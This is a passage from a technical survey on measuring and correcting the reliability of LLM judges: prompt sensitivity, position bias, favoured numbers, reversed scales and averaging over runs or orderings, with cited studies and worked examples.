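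More detailed instructions and written reasoning made some judges less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of chat replies, its prompt consistency score, where lower is better, fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt and to 0.01 when it also wrote out its reasoning. For GPT-4o mini, the same changes raised the score from 0.11 to 0.21 and then to 0.47.

Prompt consistency also misses shifts that affect every rating equally. If a new wording lowered every rating by exactly one point, the same texts would still share a rating, so prompt consistency would not change. The average rating under each wording would show the shift.

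### Why reliability depends on the texts

Alpha, the intraclass correlation and marginal reliability all depend on how large the noise is relative to the differences between texts. A judge therefore looks less reliable on texts of similar quality, even if its scores are no noisier.

Suppose a judge rates 100 explanations twice and gives 90 of them the same rating both times. If half of its ratings are 4s and half are 5s, alpha is 0.80. If 95% are 5s, alpha is about −0.05, because random ratings in those proportions would match about as often. This may be part of the reason fluency has low alphas on SummEval, if the judges found most of the summaries fluent. Yagubyan's answers also had similar scores, averaging above 9 out of 10. If those scores had varied more, with a standard deviation of 2 points between texts, the same noise would give an intraclass correlation of about 0.92.

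Choi and colleagues write that a judge with low marginal reliability lacks the basic capability for the job. Zhu (2026) objects in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that reliability depends on the spread of the answers as well as the judge's errors. Zhu built short answers to science questions so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known in advance, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 check them. A common reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors. In a simulation with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only the spread of the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

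Choi and colleagues found that all seven models had low marginal reliability, between 0.34 and 0.53, when rating whether chat replies were understandable. Nearly all the replies may have been understandable, which would leave the judges little to distinguish.

The standard deviation between repeated ratings of the same explanation measures noise in rating points. Unlike alpha, it doesn't depend directly on how the other explanations vary. A researcher who also reports alpha can give the spread of the ratings next to it.

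Zhu's judge also accepted 10.4% of the items missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Neither the reliability coefficient nor repeated runs would have revealed this leniency. Zhu could measure it because the correct verdicts were known.

### Repeatable and wrong

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Tiwari had two small open models score 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Nine people also scored the answers.

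| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama's scores were more repeatable but less accurate. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the poor accuracy, since their scores correlated at 0.967 on average. Agreement that high is unusual for open-ended answers, so it may be hard to reproduce with ordinary explanations.

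A much larger experiment shows the same gap with stronger judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. The total score, from 0 to 1,000, is the sum of five scores of up to 200 each. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays. The judges had no evidence to check the essays against, so the results apply to explanations only by analogy.

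Severity is a rater's general tendency to score high or low. Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human scores on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. This 219-point gap equals almost 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

The human scores came from online essay-correction services, so they are an uncertain baseline, but the gap between judges does not depend on that baseline. Two trained raters had scored every English essay, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, compared with 15% to 33% between the most and least severe judges.

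Because every judge scored every Brazilian essay three times, Sunkavalli could divide the total variance among its sources.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and essay topics | 60.2% |
| Severity of the judge | 16.7% |
| A judge's particular reaction to an essay or topic | 15.3% |
| Repeated runs | 7.8% |

Repeated runs of the same judge account for 7.8% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges account for about four times as much. Rerunning one judge measures only the variance between runs.

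Lowering the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge, but changed the severity of each of the 11 judges by at most 9 points out of 1,000. Paraphrasing the prompt left the judges' order of severity almost the same on the Portuguese essays (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed it much more on the English ones (0.56).

Sunkavalli also looked for halo, the influence of a rater's overall impression on separate scores. A judge that rates an explanation for clarity, completeness and support in one answer might raise all three scores because the text reads well. In the planned analysis, judges showed more halo than trained raters, but the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. When Sunkavalli later compared them on the same essays and criteria, most judges showed less halo than either human rater. Sunkavalli treats the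 comparison as unresolved. Asking for each score in a separate request reduced the median halo measure for six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. The G-Eval prompt already asks for one criterion at a time.

### When the model changes

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. The last column converts each shift to a scale from 1 to 5.

| Change of model | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) | Equivalent on a 1 to 5 scale |
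|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.08 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.28 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They had no common direction, so nobody could have predicted the second Sonnet shift from the first. If the shift carried over, a team that upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through a project would have seen scores drop by half a point even if the explanations were no worse. The study used models hosted on Amazon's platform, so some of each shift could come from the software that runs the model. Users of hosted judges would see the combined effect.

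Keeping the old version is not always possible. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli between the Portuguese and English parts of the study. An easier precaution is to keep a fixed set of texts and score them again after any change. In simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, for Opus, took about 100 essays.

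### What averaging several runs can repair

Averaging reduces noise but not bias, and for k independent runs the effect is:

> expected squared error = bias² + variance of one run / k

In the example with two reasoning texts, the judge gives explanation A an average score of 3.5. The correct score under the level descriptions is 3, so the bias is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. The variance of a single run is 0.35 with ordinary ratings and 0.25 with weighted scores.

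| Runs averaged | Squared error, ordinary ratings | Squared error, weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Averaging five runs removes most of the variation between runs that averaging can remove, and probability weighting then makes little difference. Further runs make the score more stable, but they bring it closer to 3.5 rather than 3.

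Majority voting works similarly. If a judge gets a yes-or-no question right in 70% of runs, the majority of three is right 78% of the time. At 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, so voting makes the judge worse on that question. The gains on SummaC suggest that questions the judge usually gets right had more influence there.

Yagubyan found that one run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and that 11 runs were needed to match it 95% of the time. On questions with flip rates of 10% or more, reaching 90% took 15 runs. These figures measure how quickly the verdict settles, but the verdict of 50 runs can still be wrong.

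Nine of Sunkavalli's twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 in a single run, and the other three reached it when two runs were averaged. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two trained raters were from each other.

Averaging repeated runs of one prompt also doesn't reduce the variance from its wording. Suppose the choice among reasonable wordings adds a variance of 0.1 to the 0.35 from each run. Averaging ten runs with one wording leaves a variance of 0.1 + 0.035 = 0.135, while averaging one run from each of ten wordings leaves 0.01 + 0.035 = 0.045 for the same number of requests.

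Using several judges helps reduce the errors on which they differ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies this to comparisons between systems. If a judge favors one system's explanations, rating more of them will not remove the advantage, but adding other judges can reduce it. The paper also notes that with only one run per text, researchers cannot separate a judge's response to a particular text from random noise, so it uses three.

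Averaging the scores of more judges does not remove an error the judges share. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve judges scored the Brazilian essays below the human reference, and the average of all twelve was still about 88 points too low.

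## Position bias in comparisons and in rating scales

An LLM judge has position bias if its verdict depends on the order of items in the prompt. Researchers first measured this by showing a judge two texts and then swapping their order. A prompt for rating a single explanation usually lists the five rating levels, and their order also affects the score.

### Early tests on pairs of answers

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders. In the remaining cases in the table, the judge responded in the wrong format.

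| Judge | Consistent after the swap | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The prompt told the judges to avoid position bias, but they still showed it. Claude-v1 also seems to have been biased towards the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, it favoured the first answer in only 11.2% of cases and the second in 28.7%.

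This test was deliberately hard because the two answers were nearly equal, so either verdict was defensible. When GPT-4 instead compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders in 98.8% of cases.

The order of the answers can still change which of two chatbots looks better. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna won 2.5% of the 80 comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, with Vicuna winning 51.3% when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second.

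*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of order from the ordinary variation between reruns, using 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its most common verdict in 96% of identical reruns, but it preferred the same answer in only 82% of pairs when the two answers switched places, so most of its inconsistency came from the order. The direction of the bias also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly neutral on MT-Bench but leaned towards the second answer on a set of software development tasks.

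Shi and colleagues found that position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. Part of this relationship comes from how they measured the quality gap. They estimated it from the judges' own win rates and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, so inconsistent verdicts make the estimated gap smaller. The comparison with LLaMA-13B supports the conclusion and doesn't have this problem.

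### Position bias in current models

Some recent judges have almost no overall preference for either position. In MT-Bench tests by Norman and colleagues, the share of first answers chosen differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning where models had it, so the same models might show more or less position bias in normal use.

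A judge can change many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped and still show only a small average preference for one position. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 20% of pairs after a swap and never calls a tie. If it always favours the first position in those pairs, it picks the first answer 60% of the time overall. That figure falls to 50% if it favours each position equally often, so the average shows no bias.

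Norman and colleagues therefore also report how often a swap changed the verdict. The median rate for 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder set. Small models can change their verdicts much more often. On 1,120 pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

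A judge that shows little position bias on chatbot answers may show much more on other texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from one half on MT-Bench. But when it compared SummEval summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. In 794 of those it chose the second summary both times, and in only one did it choose the first both times. Anyone who uses a judge to compare explanations should therefore run the swap test on explanations.

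### What the swap test costs

The swap test takes two requests per pair, one for each order. There are several ways to combine the results:

- Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise call a tie.
- Wang, Li and colleagues have the judge score both answers in both orders, then average each answer's scores.
- *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) averages the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives explanation B a 90% chance of being better than A when B comes first and 60% when it comes second, the result is 75%.

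Zheng and colleagues also describe an option that takes less computation, which is to show each pair once in a random order. Over many pairs, neither system gains an advantage from its position, but any single verdict may still be due to the order. If the verdict changes when the order is swapped, and one answer really is better, then exactly one of the two verdicts is right, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out. Running both orders doesn't show which one, but it shows that the pair needs a closer look.

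Another option that needs only one request per pair is to estimate the judge's position bias and subtract it. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* does this by shifting the log-odds of every verdict by the same amount, so that neither position is favored on average. The shift would have to be estimated again for each task, since the bias can change between tasks.

For a fixed budget, judging a comparison in both orders seems slightly better than repeating it in one order. With GPT-4 as the judge, Wang, Li and colleagues spent $6.38 either way on their 80 questions. Six runs in one order agreed with the human majority 60.9% of the time, compared with 62.5% for three runs in each order, a difference of about one question. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%.

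The benefit of correcting for position bias also depends on how biased the judge is. *LCES* (2025) graded student essays by comparing them in pairs. On one collection of essays, Mistral 7B changed its verdict on 51.4% of pairs when the order was reversed, and the correction raised its agreement with human grades from 0.510 to 0.536. On the same collection, the correction slightly lowered GPT-4o mini's agreement, from 0.664 to 0.658.

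### The list of levels as a multiple-choice question

A judge that rates a single explanation still chooses among five level descriptions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat this as a multiple-choice question, and language models are known to favour certain positions in such questions. For example, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer among the four options of a general knowledge test. When the models answered without reasoning, this changed accuracy by up to 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3 1.7B and up to 3.6 for GPT-5.2.

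Bias is harder to detect in ratings. In the usual order the last level is a 5, so a judge that often picks the last level may simply be reading good texts. Xu and colleagues solved this by listing the levels in ten orders. Five are rotations of the usual order:

> 1 2 3 4 5
> 2 3 4 5 1
> 3 4 5 1 2
> 4 5 1 2 3
> 5 1 2 3 4

The other five orders are rotations of 5 4 3 2 1. Each number keeps its description and changes only its place in the list. Reversing the meaning of the numbers, so that 1 is best, tests a different bias. Across the ten orders, each rating appears twice in every place. A judge that gives a text a 4 in all ten orders picks each place twice, so an unbiased judge picks each place 20% of the time, however good or bad the texts are.

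Six open models rated chatbot answers from MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench, stories from the HANNA collection, and summaries from SummEval. The total was 2,816 items, counting each criterion separately. The judges ran at temperature 0 and wrote feedback before giving a whole-number rating. The table shows how often they chose the level listed first or last.

| Judge | First, SummEval | Last, SummEval | First, HANNA | Last, HANNA |
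|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 21.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 21.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 13.9% | 29.3% |

Gemma-3-27B had the strongest bias and favoured the last level listed, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral. All six judges had the same prompts, so the direction of the bias must come from the model. A prompt that lists the levels from 1 to 5 would tend to raise Gemma-3-27B's ratings and lower GPT-OSS-20B's.

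The bias persisted on other scales. For Gemma-3-27B, it was weakest with three levels and strongest with nine. For most of the judges, three or five levels produced less bias than two or nine.

Changes to the prompt helped only a little. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced the bias by 1%, and asking it to check the text step by step reduced it by 8%. Writing the levels as prose instead of a list increased it by 21%. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it the most, by about a third. Changing the temperature made no difference.

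Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces position bias. More reasoning effort did not reliably reduce the bias of the two GPT-OSS judges, but Li, Li and colleagues found that models with long reasoning showed almost no position bias in the multiple-choice tests. The difference might arise because reasoning can find the one correct answer to a knowledge question, whereas a text can fall between two rating levels. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that leaving out written reasoning reduced the most extreme order effects in pairwise comparisons.

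### The order of criteria

Some prompts ask for several scores at once, such as clarity, completeness and support. Xu and colleagues tested whether the order of these criteria matters, using the six HANNA criteria and the four SummEval criteria. They rotated the criteria the same way they had rotated the levels and left the scale unchanged.

A criterion's position in the list affected its score in 58 of 60 judge-criterion combinations. The average gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and the collection. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. On HANNA, the same judge scored a story's engagement 0.52 points above its average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

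A judge whose ratings barely depend on the order of levels can still have this bias. GPT-OSS-120B's average gap was 0.25 points on HANNA and 0.30 on SummEval. Asking for a rating on one criterion per request, as G-Eval does, avoids the problem but takes more requests.

### How much averaging over orderings helps

Averaging a text's ratings over the ten balanced orders cancels most of the effect of order. Xu and colleagues tested whether this also improves agreement with people by comparing it with averaging over ten random orders and over ten repeats of the usual order.

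They also estimated the strength of each judge's bias by splitting the logit of each rating into three parts: how well the level fits the text, how much the judge favours that number in general, and the effect of the level's place in the list. The strength is the standard deviation of the third part across the five places. For Gemma-3-27B it is 0.72, so a place with an effect one standard deviation above average roughly doubles a level's weight (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05).

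The last two columns give the change in the Pearson correlation with human ratings when balanced orders replace repeats of the usual order.

| Judge | Strength of bias | Change, HANNA | Change, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.40 | +0.075 | +0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.15 | +0.021 | +0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.23 | −0.009 | +0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 | +0.076 | +0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.52 | −0.004 | +0.035 |
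| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | +0.070 | +0.027 |

Eight of the twelve changes are statistically significant, and all eight are improvements. Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging over orders helps mainly when a judge is strongly biased, but the size of the gain does not closely follow the strength of the bias. Gemma-3-12B had the second strongest bias and gained nothing on HANNA, while Qwen3.5-27B had a much weaker bias and gained the most there.

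Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. The difference in correlation was never more than 0.015, and in ten of the twelve cases it was not statistically significant. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

Some of this improvement probably comes from breaking ties rather than removing position bias. At temperature 0, ten repeats of the same prompt almost always give the same whole number, while ratings from ten different orders vary more, so their averages tie less often. A result from Qwen3.5-9B supports this explanation. Its correlation on HANNA rose from 0.22 to 0.31 at higher temperatures, although its position bias stayed the same.

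When four answers or summaries were compared, switching from the usual order of the rating levels to balanced orders changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. Ties may inflate this figure too, because two of the four candidates can easily share the highest whole-number rating, and averaging across orders then breaks the tie. GPT-OSS-120B's top candidate changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even though the model had almost no overall bias, which Xu and colleagues attribute to variation in the ratings of individual texts. The order of the levels can decide a close contest, but these figures don't show how often it reverses a clear preference.

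### Combining orderings with weighted scores

Averaging over orders also works with probability-weighted scores:

1. Write several versions of the prompt with the levels in different orders, keeping each number with its description.
2. Read the probabilities of the five ratings from each version and renormalise them.
3. For each rating, average its probability over the versions. Match the probabilities by number, not by place in the list.
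4. Calculate the weighted score from the averaged probabilities.

Suppose a judge would give explanation A the probabilities used earlier (0.01, 0.04, 0.25, 0.55 and 0.15) if it had no position bias, for a weighted score of 3.79. Its bias doubles the weight of whichever level comes last. In the usual order, the weight of a 5 rises from 0.15 to 0.30, and the five weights add up to 1.15. The score becomes:

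> (3.79 + 5 × 0.15) / 1.15 = 3.95

The same calculation for the other rotations gives these scores.

| Order of levels | Weighted score for A |
|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 | 3.95 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 3.76 |
| 3 4 5 1 2 | 3.72 |
| 4 5 1 2 3 | 3.63 |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | 3.86 |
| Average | 3.79 |

The order alone moves the score by up to 0.32 points, and averaging the weighted scores from the five orders almost exactly recovers the unbiased score. Averaging the probabilities first gives the same result, and the averaged probabilities are worth keeping because they also give the standard deviation and the chance of a 4 or higher.

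Xu and colleagues used whole-number ratings, so their results do not show how much this combination would improve agreement with people. The improvement may be smaller than in their experiment, because weighted scores already break most ties. A reasonable approach is to score each explanation in a sample with three to five random orders. If the scores hardly change between orders, one order is enough for the remaining explanations.

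### Whether the evidence should come first

Nobody appears to have tested whether a judge rates an explanation differently when the evidence comes after it rather than before it. Researchers usually put the source first and keep that layout throughout, as in the summary-rating prompts of *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) and *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026).

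Putting the evidence before the explanation may help, because a language model of this kind processes its prompt from left to right and can use the evidence while processing the explanation only if the evidence comes first. But the model can use both when it writes the rating, so the order may make little difference.

The closest experiments changed the order of the evidence and tested models that answer questions rather than models that act as judges. Li, Li and colleagues put the one useful document at different positions among 20 documents. In English, this changed accuracy by up to 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3 1.7B. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), some models that were easily misled by conflicting evidence, such as Qwen3 8B, did notably better when the correct evidence came first. Reasoning models were generally less sensitive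 to the order.

These results give some reason to check whether the order of documents in a long case file affects the ratings, especially with a small judge model. A researcher could test this by scoring the same hundred explanations twice, once with the evidence first and once with it last, and comparing both sets of scores with human ratings.

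## Bias towards particular numbers, scale lengths and scale directions

A judge can be biased towards a particular number regardless of its position in the list of levels. Averaging ratings over different orders of the list does not remove this bias, because reordering the levels does not change their numbers. Weighting the ratings by probability does not remove it either, because the bias affects the probabilities themselves.

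### How a favourite number changes the weighted score

Suppose a judge doubles the weight of a 3 for every explanation it rates. In explanation A's original distribution, the weight of a 3 rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and the five weights add up to 1.25. The score falls from 3.79 to:

> (3.79 + 3 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 3.63

If the judge doubles the weight of some other rating k, and m is the score it would have given without the preference, the score changes by:

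> p(k) × (k − m) / (1 + p(k))

A bias towards one number moves the score towards that number, but only slightly if the judge gave it a low probability. The judge put only 8% probability on 3 for explanation B, so a bias towards 3 lowers B's score by 0.09 points, compared with 0.16 for A. A bias towards 4 distorts the comparison more, because it raises A to 3.86 and lowers B to 4.15, shrinking the gap from 0.44 to 0.28.

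### Where the preference comes from

Much of the preference seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, had four small open models rate translations from 0 to 9 before and after this training. The trained versions gave a great many 8s, even for language pairs where the human scores were spread quite differently. For English to German, the kurtosis of Gemma 7B's ratings, which measures how sharply they pile up around one value, rose from 0.27 to 128, compared with 1.5 for the human scores.

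The trained versions were still usually the better judges, because the raw models followed the instructions poorly. Across all models and language pairs, higher kurtosis went with lower agreement with people (a correlation of −0.60), and Sato and colleagues suggest using kurtosis to choose a judge when no human ratings exist. That could mislead, because if the translations are all about equally good, even an unbiased judge will give similar ratings and correlate poorly with people. English to German, where the problem looked worst, also had the most sharply peaked human scores.

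### Subtracting the preference

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure the preference by asking the judge for a random number. A model without favourites would give every number on the scale the same probability. The researchers word the request in ten ways, read the probability of each number y, renormalise and average the results to get P_random(y). They then calculate a correction for each number:

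> B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y)

U(y) is the equal share, 0.2 for each of five ratings. When the judge rates a text, they add the correction to the logit l(y) of each rating before applying softmax:

> corrected probabilities = softmax(l(y) + λ × B(y))

The number λ sets the strength of the correction, and the researchers choose it using texts that people have already scored. The final score is the usual weighted average.

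The judge that doubles the weight of a 3 might pick 3 a third of the time when asked for a random number, and each of the other numbers a sixth of the time. B is then −0.51 for 3 and 0.18 for the rest. With λ = 1, the correction halves the weight of a 3 relative to the others, and A's score returns to 3.79. With λ = 0.5, the score only reaches 3.72.

In another version, the researchers put the instructions for the rating task before the request for a random number, because a judge's preference may depend on the task. They also tested an older method, contextual calibration, which gives the judge a meaningless text such as "N/A" and treats the resulting probabilities as the judge's preference. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human scores, averaged over five open models.

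| Task | No correction | Random numbers | Random numbers, with task instructions | Meaningless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |

About four fifths of the large gain on sentence similarity comes from one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.075 to 0.470 with task instructions. This judge was nearly useless for the task before the correction and remained far behind the alternatives after it. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 0.796 without any correction.

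The chatbot answers come from HelpSteer2, a collection that people scored from 0 to 4. The correction did not reliably improve agreement with these scores. The average Spearman correlation rose a little, but the Pearson correlation fell for all five judges with both versions of the method. Asato and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a judge can favour one number when rating and another when picking at random. Most of the judges gave the majority of answers a 3, although the most common human score was 4. They seldom chose 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made a 3 even more likely.

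The correction improved the absolute scores more than their ranking. For summary coherence, the version with task instructions cut the average squared error from 2.15 to 1.02, which matters to anyone who accepts texts above a fixed rating. On HelpSteer2, the error fell only from 1.75 to 1.69.

Favourite numbers also differ between models and scales. Llama and Prometheus tended to pick the highest numbers, and Gemma favoured both ends of the scale. Qwen and Mistral tended to pick 1, but their preferences changed on the 1 to 5 scale, so a preference measured on one scale may not apply to another.

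The strength of the correction, λ, is also hard to choose. When the researchers allowed values up to 10 instead of 1, the average correlation for summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the best value on the tuning texts was not the best on the others. The method also requires access to logits, so in practice it requires an open model.

Sato and colleagues tried to correct the ratings with human scores instead. They gave more weight to ratings that the judge gives less often than people do, and less weight to those it gives more often. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the correlation on English-to-German translations from 0.347 to 0.380 but lowered it on English grammar corrections from 0.180 to 0.021.

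### Reversing the scale

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tests whether judges follow the level descriptions or the numbers attached to them. Seven judges rated texts from five collections on the usual scale and on a reversed one, where 1 means excellent and 5 very poor. The researchers converted each reversed rating to the usual scale by subtracting it from 6, or from 11 for the one collection that used ten levels. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same rating both ways after this conversion.

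Because judges also change some ratings in an ordinary rerun, the researchers ran the usual scale twice and calculated:

> deficit = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary run and a reversed run

Two judges that rated the SummEval summaries show why this matters.

| | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating after reversal | 80.8% | 81.9% |
| Same rating in an ordinary rerun | 97.7% | 86.2% |
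| Deficit, in percentage points | 16.9 | about 4 |

GPT-5.4 changes nearly as many ratings in an ordinary rerun as it does when the scale is reversed, whereas Gemma almost never changes a rating until the scale is reversed. This difference does not appear in the first row, where the two judges look equally robust.

The deficit exceeded the researchers' noise allowance of 2 percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and collection. In 25 of them, the 95% interval also excluded zero. Larger models sometimes had bigger deficits. The Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters had a bigger deficit than the one with 27 billion on four of the five collections.

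Ratings of how well a source supports a text may be less affected than other ratings. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit for consistency with the article. On BiGGen-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with separate level descriptions for each task, grounding was the least affected ability. The researchers suggest that judges are less affected when they can check a text against a source. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this explanation, since its largest deficit, 8.7 points, was for consistency.

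Reversing a 1 to 5 scale cannot reveal a bias towards 3, because 3 stays 3 when the scale is reversed. The judge that doubles the weight of a 3 therefore gives explanation A a score of 3.63 in both directions, and averaging the two scores does not change the error.

If the judge favours other numbers, averaging the scores from the two scales removes part of the error. For example, if the judge doubles the weight of a 5, A scores 3.95 on the usual scale and 3.76 on the reversed scale after conversion. The average, 3.86, is closer to the unbiased 3.79 than the usual score is, but further away than the reversed score. The errors would cancel fully only if they were the same size and in opposite directions.

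Averaging one run in each scale direction usually worked better than a single ordinary run. It raised the rank correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, by 0.003 to 0.040, and raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases where one of two answers was known to be better. But averaging any two runs can break ties and reduce noise, so the researchers also compared this mixed average with the average of two ordinary runs and the average of two reversed runs, using four open judges on all five collections. The mixed average was not clearly better than both alternatives in any of these 20 cases.

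On one collection of answer pairs, combining an ordinary run with a reversed-scale run made Gemma-4-31B 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two ordinary runs did, but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed runs did. On SummEval, the same judge agreed with people slightly less with the combination than with two ordinary runs. Reversing the scale is more useful for testing a judge than for correcting it, and the test needs only a sample of explanations.

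### Letters, Roman numerals and scored examples

Replacing the digits with other labels is one possible way to avoid bias towards particular numbers. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried letters from E to A and Roman numerals from i to v. They also changed the order of the levels and, in a separate test, added a reference answer with a score attached. The table shows the percentage of ratings on BiGGen-Bench that differed from those given with an ordinary 1 to 5 prompt and no reference answer.

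| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
| Letters | 18.2 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Reference answer scored 5 | 45.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 35.4 |

These percentages include changes that an ordinary rerun would also produce, because the researchers did not subtract them. Agreement with human ratings changed much less than the models' ratings did. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.567 with digits, 0.563 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals.

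Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, such as letters or a descending list, and warn against a random order of levels, but their data only weakly support this advice. GPT-4o's correlation on BiGGen-Bench was highest, at 0.595, when the levels were in random order. Letters helped DeepSeek-V3 slightly on the two collections with human ratings and made no consistent difference for the other judges.

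New labels also complicate the weighted score in two ways that digits do not. The numerals i, ii, iii and iv begin with the same letter and may share a first token, so calculating their probabilities can require several token positions. The letter A is a single token, but it is also a common first word of a sentence, so some of its probability may not reflect a rating.

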